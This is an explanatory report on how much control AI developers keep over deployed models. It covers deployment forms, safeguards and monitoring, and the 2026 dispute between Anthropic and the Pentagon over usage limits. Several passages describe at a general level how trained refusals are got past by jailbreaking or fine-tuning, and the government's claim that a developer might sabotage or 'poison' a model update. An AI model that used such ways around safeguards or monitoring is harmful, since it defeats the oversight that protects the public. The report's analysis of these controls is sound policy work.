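# Can AI developers keep control of their models after deployment?

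## What does a developer control once a model is in use?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company that trains a model, its developer, is the first to decide who may use it and how. Deployment means making the model available. The developer may run it on its own computers for paying users, give a copy to someone else to run, or publish it for anyone to download. After deployment, the developer's control depends mostly on where the copies are and who runs them.

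"Control" here means the developer's power over who uses a model and for what. This is separate from whether the model obeys, since a model could follow instructions perfectly after its developer had lost all say over who gives them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A developer needs some of both, because the technical means to stop a model are of little use to a company that has no authority to use them.

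Three pressures work against a developer's control of a model in use. A state may compel the developer to supply the model, forbid it from doing so, or punish it for the terms it sets. Customers and rivals may put commercial pressure on the developer to drop limits on the model's use. Competitors may copy the model by taking its weights or by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

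### Weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the strength of each connection is usually called a weight. Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the process repeats across an enormous body of data. The developer ends up with a very long list of numbers, which the policy research organisation RAND describes as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of the model.

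To use the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers using the weights at each connection, and reads the answer from the last layer. Any suitable computer with the same weights and running software will do the same thing, so a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost and, according to VentureBeat's summary of RAND's argument, could use the full model for a tiny fraction of it. They still need chips to run the model. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning, to change how it behaves.

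However, a copy of the weights does not include the contract or the software around the model, such as filters, logs and customer accounts.

### Six controls

The commercial versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, have three layers of protection: training, safeguards that operate in real time, and a usage policy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these layers as background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer that hosts its own model can also monitor use, update or withdraw the model, and close a customer's account.

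Trained behaviour is the only one of the six that is inside the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and may also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Attackers can get past the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowd-sourced project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which got a leading model to break its developer's rules.

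Real-time classifiers are separate programs that score prompts or outputs and can flag or block them. The same assessment rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Monitoring covers a longer period. The developer (or whoever hosts the model) keeps records of use and looks for patterns that a single exchange would not reveal. For example, a would-be car thief can ask how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires to touch together in another, and neither question would raise much suspicion alone.

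A developer's usage policy sets contractual limits on what customers may do with the model. If the model turns out to have a flaw, the developer can replace it or take it off sale. The developer can also close one customer's account without affecting the others.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) treats these safeguards as threats to a military buyer. The supplier can build restrictions into the model or its terms, change the model while the customer is relying on it, use the possibility of withdrawal as leverage, and leave the customer unable to reconstruct why the model refused a request. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing, but it seems right that a developer can use any control it has over a misbehaving customer against one that merely disagrees with it. How many of these threats are real depends on how the customer gets the model.

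### Four forms of deployment

In the simplest form of deployment, the developer hosts the model. Customers use it through an app or by sending requests from their own software, and the weights stay on the developer's machines.

A cloud partner may host the model instead of the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to many companies' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS says that when a developer delivers a model, the Bedrock team copies the software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, and that the developer has no access to those accounts.

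Some customers, mostly governments with classified work, want the model inside a network that outsiders cannot reach. The California court examined one such case, the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, which is Anthropic's line of models for national security users.

Finally, a developer can publish the weights. The result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

The following is roughly how much of each of the six controls a developer keeps under each of the four forms. "In full" means that the developer keeps as much of the control as it would have on its own servers, though the control may not always work.

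| Control | Hosted by the developer | Hosted by a cloud partner | Inside a customer's closed network | Published as open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained behaviour | In full | In full | In part | In part |
| Real-time classifiers | In full | In part | Not at all | Not at all |
| Monitoring | In full | In part | Not at all | Not at all |
| Usage policy | In full | In full | In part | In part |
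| Update or withdraw | In full | In part | Not at all | Not at all |
| Close an account | In full | In part | Not at all | Not at all |

When a developer offers its model through a cloud partner, it mostly keeps its controls, but indirectly. Google Cloud, which sells Claude alongside Google's own models, runs its own automated classifiers. If they detect something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, let authorised employees read them, and suspend the customer. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this kind of prompt logging by default. Anthropic's commercial terms still govern the use of Claude there, and Google uses its monitoring to enforce them. Anthropic's usage policy therefore still applies in full, but Anthropic keeps only partial control over classifiers and account closure, because Google decides what counts as suspicious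 and whose access to end.

A developer also depends on AWS to update or withdraw a model on Bedrock, because the running copy is in accounts that the developer cannot enter. Presumably the contracts between the two companies provide for this. If so, "in part" slightly understates the developer's control in ordinary times, but the dependence on AWS would matter if the two companies disagreed.

Monitoring has changed the most. AWS generally doesn't let developers see prompts or outputs. Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It keeps a list of these "covered models", for which prompts and outputs are retained by default for at least 30 days on every platform, including those of cloud partners. Anthropic told organisations that had been using Claude with no retention to set it up before they could use the covered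 models. Google's customers must agree to share the data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Bedrock traffic to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what a classifier has flagged.

InfoQ (2026) quoted one critic of this, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between companies and model providers, and that without it the service was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Anthropic then began to change course. The Stack reported a plan to keep the data on infrastructure owned by the customer, where automated systems supplied by Anthropic would do the monitoring. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls the system EFS and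 lists Bedrock, Google's platform and Microsoft Foundry among the places that will support it. If it works as described, Anthropic would still have a form of monitoring, through software running on machines it does not own.

A developer loses much more control when its model runs on a closed network. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and that it cannot see the prompts. The government did not rebut this. Claude Gov includes a program that records risk scores for prompts, but it gives Anthropic no control because Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot patch the model from outside. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model to replace it, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new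 model before it goes into service.

Trained refusals and the usage policy still give the developer some control over a copy inside a customer's closed network. The refusals are built into the weights, so they keep working without the developer's help. But the developer will not learn when users find a way around them, and anyone with access to the weights could in principle retrain the model. The usage policy still applies because the customer has signed it, but the developer has no means of its own to detect a breach. These points rest on one deployment, and another customer might accept a classifier that blocks prompts, though a customer running the software on its own machines could presumably turn it off. This deployment also weakens Wei and Shu's list somewhat, because an unrequested update or a sudden shutdown is a real possibility with a hosted model but, on these facts, not with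 a copy already inside a closed network.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can run them where no one is watching. The published model still has its trained refusals, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, notes that users can get past them by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so as to defeat the refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. That makes sense, since a model trained to refuse still has the underlying knowledge, while someone would have to teach it to a model that never saw the material. The developer can also write usage restrictions into the licence and could sue a company that openly ignored them, but it will never be able to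 identify most of the people who download the model.

A closed military network and a public download give the developer the same level of control on the six measures, but they differ in other ways. In the military case, the developer chose the customer and knows exactly who has the copy, and that customer has its own reasons to guard it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use against documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Fifteen of them, including account identity, output filtering and off-switches, rely on technology already in commercial use, but they work only while whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, though controls on the surrounding platform can persist. The ratings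 are one author's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

### Contractual and technical limits

Under a contractual limit, the customer promises not to do something but remains able to do it, and faces consequences if the developer finds out. Under a technical limit, the system itself prevents the forbidden action or at least makes it harder.

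AWS's *Data retention* describes a simple technical control. A business can set its Bedrock account to retain no prompts or outputs. If one of its programmers then calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error, without anyone having to spot a violation or involve a lawyer. A usage policy clause that forbids some application of the model doesn't block requests by itself. If neither the model's training nor a classifier stops a forbidden request, the model will carry it out, and the clause has an effect only if somebody notices.

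In hosted deployments the two kinds of control usually support each other. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* is a contract in which the customer accepts that Google will store its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them. The addendum also controls access, because the models it covers stay off until someone with authority at the customer accepts it in Google's console. Google can then use the stored data to check whether the customer is keeping to its terms, and can suspend a customer that isn't. Without the logs and control over the account, a developer would have only the customer's promise to comply. The California court described the usage policy for the Pentagon's work this way, calling it "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technology to enforce.

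Contractual limits have some advantages over technical ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial Claude model, and the model refused some of its prompts. The agency's mission gave it good reason to send them, but a trained refusal takes little account of who the user is, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable there. A contract could have included an exception for the agency in one sentence. Contractual limits also have some force, at least with a customer that cares about its reputation or expects to need the developer again. A developer with no access to the copy it has delivered can still refuse to supply the next model.

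## Can a developer hold a military customer to its usage limits?

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners and with fewer safeguards than an ordinary business customer gets. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that only some of the commercial model's three layers of protection carry over. Claude Gov has a usage policy, but instead of real-time safeguards that can intervene, it has only a program that produces risk scores Anthropic cannot read. Its training also differs. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which Anthropic filed in a second lawsuit over the same dispute, says that the company's commercial models may refuse to work with classified material and that Claude Gov was trained to handle it.

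The usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it let the Pentagon analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow it.

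Suppose an analyst loaded the movement records of a million Americans into Claude Gov and asked it to list everyone who had attended a protest. The model might refuse, if its training covered the case. If it didn't refuse, the monitoring program might record a high risk score, but nobody at Anthropic would see it. Anthropic would find out only if someone told it, perhaps a partner company or a journalist. It could then complain, sue, or decline to supply the next model, but the analyst would already have the list.

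The restrictions did not bother the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic claims that the department "did not object" to the restrictions when it started using the models. This is consistent with the court's finding that the department did not treat them as a security risk before the dispute.

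### The negotiation

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets a government use a model for anything the law permits. The clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

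On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this demand general policy in a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. (The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) According to Defense One (2026), Hegseth gave the under secretary for research and engineering 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* quotes the memorandum as also requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

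That under secretary, Emil Michael, was also negotiating with Anthropic. On a plain reading, he now had orders to reject any usage policy that added restrictions beyond those in law. He still kept exchanging emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their exchange ran from 4 December to 4 March.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, for quite different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued against fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop, mostly on grounds of reliability. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that today's frontier models make too many mistakes to power them. He said the department had not taken up his offer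 to work with it on improving reliability.

The argument about surveillance was that the law has fallen behind. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, and until recently, assembling them into a picture of one person's life, let alone everyone's, would have taken an enormous staff. A capable model could do this automatically. So a surveillance programme might be lawful even though Congress never considered anything like it when it wrote the law. Better models would make this problem worse, even as they weakened the reliability objection to autonomous weapons.

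Anthropic defended both limits as technical advice and as a matter of values. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their failure modes, and were not an attempt to second-guess the department's expertise. Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and the purpose for which its founders had set it up. The Pentagon could in principle have answered the technical objection with its own tests, but it could respond to the moral one only by overruling Anthropic or buying elsewhere.

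Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

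Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another provider. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards.

It is hard to tell how far apart the two sides were by then. In an interview that day, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that the Pentagon had not agreed to Anthropic's exceptions "in any meaningful way". But on 4 March, after the designation had been decided, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

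### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said on 26 February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human involvement, The Hacker News reported. He said the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

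In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official gave a practical reason for the Pentagon to fight limits on two uses it did not want. The official said there was considerable grey area around what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the department could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual cases or might find Claude unexpectedly blocking a task.

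The objection is serious because a commander needs to know before an attack, and preferably before buying a system, that it will perform a lawful task. Suppose a swarm of drones attacks a base, and an officer switches on a defensive system but has no time to approve each shot. One lawyer might call that a fully autonomous weapon, while another might say the officer is in the loop because she turned it on. An offer to be flexible doesn't entirely solve this, because even a supplier that would always say yes is one more party to reach in an emergency. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies ever wanting an approval role in operations, and the court found no evidence that it sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

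If the law on purchased data is out of date, Congress is the obvious body to fix it, because voters can remove its members but not Anthropic's executives. Amodei conceded much of this when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that a supplier may decline to sell its product for two particular purposes.

The worry that Claude might block a task is less justified than it seems, at least for Claude Gov. Neither the usage policy, which has no technical effect, nor the monitoring program could have stopped the model in the middle of an operation. Only the model's training could have, and deleting a clause from the contract would not have changed the training. According to Anthropic, Amodei told the department that he knew of no instance in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

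The complaint about grey areas is stronger. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, lawyers can still disagree about what is lawful, just as they can about what is autonomous, but the department's own lawyers settle the hard cases. They work for the same organisation as the commander and can give an answer in advance, which makes the contract more predictable for the Pentagon. But the organisation that wants to carry out the operation then also decides whether the contract allows it.

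One disputed episode worsened the quarrel. Axios reported that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot in the raid. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the department, or with partners beyond routine technical conversations.

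In his court declaration, Michael tells what may be the same story, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned the technology's use in an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not show what the concern was, or that Anthropic had acted to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department, before it imposed any penalty, that Anthropic had no objection. If the official's version is right, Anthropic had to ask another company what its own model had been doing, but Anthropic's version is that it did not ask.

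### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). The next day it published some of the contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

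The contract begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", a permission Anthropic had refused to give. This use must follow the department's operational requirements and its established procedures for safety and oversight. The limits that follow mostly refer to rules that already bind the department. For example, the contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The department writes that policy, so it can change one of the three things that set the limit.

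OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, focus on the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which carry no date. On an ordinary reading, the applicable law is whatever applies when someone uses the system. The published text does date its reference to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023, and OpenAI has the stronger argument on that point. But the sentence that cites the directive requires verification, validation and testing before deployment, not human approval of an attack. The text cites statutes by their usual names, such as the National Security Act of 1947, and the year in a statute's name does not exclude later amendments.

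The first version of the surveillance terms had the same weakness. It required the department to handle private information under laws it already had to obey: the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence agencies. It also banned "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, quoted in The Hacker News, called the executive order one of the largest loopholes for surveilling Americans' communications. Amodei made much the same point about relying on the law.

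A limit that repeats existing law still has some value. It makes illegal surveillance a breach of contract, so a company that discovers it can have grounds for ending the contract when it might otherwise have none. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. But the company still has to learn of the surveillance, and the limit doesn't prevent surveillance that is lawful but objectionable, which was the kind Anthropic was worried about.

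On 2 March OpenAI and the department added stricter terms on domestic surveillance. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and a second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal information. If the law lets the government buy and use that information, the contract restricts the department more than the law does. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. However, the ban begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to narrow it, and it covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. It might well not cover a search for a foreign suspect that also collected information about thousands of Americans.

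OpenAI's technical conditions may matter more than this wording. OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, that it operates and updates the classifiers, and that its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. This is close to the position of a developer that hosts its own model, and it would give OpenAI a way to check for violations, which Anthropic never had with Claude Gov. OpenAI also argues that running only in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons, because such weapons need a model on board. That seems right for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but it is less clear for a system that picks targets in a data centre and sends the list to the weapon.

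If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had. It did so hours after cutting Anthropic off for refusing to delete two limits that Anthropic could not enforce. A classifier run by OpenAI could block a task unexpectedly, which is what the official complained of to Axios. The Pentagon's acceptance of that risk suggests that it cared less about blocked tasks than about which side's rules would define a forbidden use. The published extracts leave open what happens if a classifier blocks something lawful. OpenAI could cite the full discretion it says it has over its safeguards, and the department could cite its contractual permission to use the models for all lawful purposes.

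Axios gives no contract wording for Google or xAI. In February it reported that the Pentagon was using OpenAI, Google and xAI models on unclassified systems, and that all three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The Pentagon was insisting on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" in both unclassified and classified work. The official claimed that one of the three companies, which Axios's report leaves unnamed, had accepted this condition and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

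### Procurement rules

A buyer with several suppliers to choose from can write its preferred terms into the standard contract. GSA tried this in March 2026, in a draft clause for the AI systems that agencies buy through it. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the developer. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the developer.

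The draft would have left a developer with very little control over a government customer's use. The usage policy would not have applied wherever it was stricter than the law, and the developer could not have used a classifier to enforce it. An irrevocable licence would have made it hard to close the account. Monitoring would have been limited too, because company staff could have read government prompts only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. But the draft also stated that its ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. Trained refusals might therefore have been the only limit to survive, which would have given developers a reason to move the restrictions they cared about from the contract into the model. This would have been an odd result for a customer who wanted predictability, since officials can read a contract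 before they sign it but usually discover a trained refusal only when the model turns down a request.

GSA narrowed its proposed licence after industry objected. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the revised June draft limited the licence to the specific purposes and scope of work in each contract, and to the model's commercially available features. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in August but asked for further changes.

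The GSA published the final clause on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government is specifically buying a system in which a language model is a material feature. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes rules on government data, foreign control and human oversight, under which developers keep ownership of their underlying models. It mentions no licence for every lawful purpose, so the irrevocable right in the March draft seems to be absent from the final clause.

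The clause may still change. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect immediately as policy. It lasts until the agency rescinds it or makes a formal rule after another round of public comment, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. The government keeps the right to suspend its use of a model at any time. The clause does not cancel Hegseth's instruction to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's own AI contracts.

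### What Anthropic's limits achieved

It is unclear whether the two limits ever changed what the Pentagon did. Amodei knew of no operation that they had obstructed. The Pentagon may have kept to them, or it may have had no wish to do either of the things they prohibited, as Parnell said. If it had breached them, Anthropic could not have seen it.

After the Pentagon objected, the limits worked as a condition of sale, and Anthropic refused to supply Claude on other terms. It could not stop the Pentagon from buying a different model on different terms, and OpenAI had a deal by that night. But the senior official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, and Hegseth's order kept Claude in service for up to six months. The Hacker News cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US used Anthropic's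 tools in a major air attack on Iran during the dispute. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore depended roughly on the difficulty of switching and on Claude's lead over the next best model, a lead that disappears when a rival catches up.

Anthropic's stand may have changed OpenAI's contract more than its own. On 26 February Amodei complained that the government could buy Americans' data without a warrant. Four days later, after a public backlash over surveillance, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the sentence about commercially acquired information. Other critics were making similar points, so the change can't be credited to Anthropic alone. But the Pentagon wanted to keep OpenAI as a supplier, and it accepted in writing part of the surveillance limit that it had refused to leave in Anthropic's terms. It added nothing similar on weapons, and OpenAI's published terms still let the department's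 own policy help decide when a human must be in control.

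## What may a government do to a developer that refuses?

A government that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else. In February and March 2026, the US government went much further against Anthropic. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, banned military contractors from doing business with it and used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Before that, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage limits.

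Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts and got opposite results. In late November 2026 the position was as follows.

| Measure | Effect | Whom it reaches | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declining to buy | The Pentagon chooses another supplier | The developer, as a seller to the Pentagon | Lawful, unless the aim is to punish speech |
| President's order | Agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | The whole federal government | A California court has blocked it |
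| Contractor ban | Military contractors end all dealings with Anthropic | Private companies, even in their civilian business | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | The Pentagon, and contractors working on those systems | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon's technology purchases | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force |
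| Defense Production Act | Would compel Anthropic to supply Claude | The developer itself | A threat only |

### Buying elsewhere, and telling others to

A government department needs no special legal power to drop a supplier. Lawfare, a national security law publication, makes this point about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not contest it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If the Pentagon had simply let the agreement expire, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

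Retaliation is an exception. When a government ends a contract because of something the contractor said, a court weighs the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The president's order went well beyond the Pentagon. The State Department, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency began ending their use of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month phase-out.

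Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Google, which supplies models to the Pentagon and sells Claude through its cloud service, would have had to give up one of those businesses.

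The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew the ban, and Lin observed that the department could enforce it quietly by giving its contracts to other companies. Even without a legal basis, the ban evidently lost Anthropic business before any court ruled on it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

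### The two laws on supply chain risk

Section 3252 is meant to protect national security systems from spies and saboteurs. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise undermine it. These systems include those used in intelligence work, military command and weapons. The Secretary may exclude a risky supplier from them, and contractors then cannot build its products into them. The law gives him no power over other agencies or over a contractor's unrelated work.

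Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology generally, including cloud services, and an agency head can use it for the agency's own purchases. It also defines supply chain risk more broadly than § 3252, using "any person" instead of "an adversary" and adding, after sabotage and malicious functions, the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

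The order places a considerable burden on contractors. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, and to expect requests to certify that they have none in the work the order covers. A software company might have to check whether any of its suppliers relies on Claude, but the order does not stop it from using Claude for other customers.

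Disputes under the two laws also go to different courts. A company can challenge a § 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 Act to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* points out. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

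### What could the Defense Production Act compel?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them ahead of its other orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The act was the only measure on the list that could have given the Pentagon a model under the terms it wanted, since the others only take business away from the developer.

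Its usefulness would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. The easier demand to defend in court would have been for the existing Claude Gov without the two remaining clauses in its usage policy. Anthropic already made this product and supplied it to the department. The clauses had no technical effect, so removing them would not have required changing the model.

Anthropic could have argued that the Act determines which orders a supplier must fill first but doesn't override its other terms. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A usage policy might well be such a term. But Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the Pentagon, so the two remaining limits look more like negotiated terms than standard ones.

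A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been much harder to defend. Anthropic does not sell a version of Claude without trained refusals, and the same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Government lawyers could have pointed out that the Act applies to anyone "capable" of performing the contract, and Anthropic is plainly capable of training a model. But training involves many judgements about what a model should say, so a court would probably have had to consider whether the order compelled speech. Soldiers would also have had to trust a model built by unwilling engineers.

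Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide how far the Act goes. Lin still treated the threat as evidence, reasoning that the Act is for companies essential to national security and that Hegseth could hardly have thought Anthropic both essential and a danger. Both could be true, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when its customer cannot do without it. But her point is a good argument against the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, since it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply the army.

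### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled on the president's order, the contractor ban and the § 3252 designation. By then the government had changed its account of the danger. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration of 17 March he called such interference "reasonably likely". A week later he filed another declaration, which discussed only the risk in updates to the model.

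The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to a deployed model, and Lin treated that silence as a concession. The government now argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. She also noted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something harmful into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from those suppliers because it had asked questions and argued in public.

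That led her to find retaliation. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, and the government could still win by proving that it would have imposed them anyway. Much of the evidence against the government came from Michael's assessment, in which he wrote that the risk increased as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

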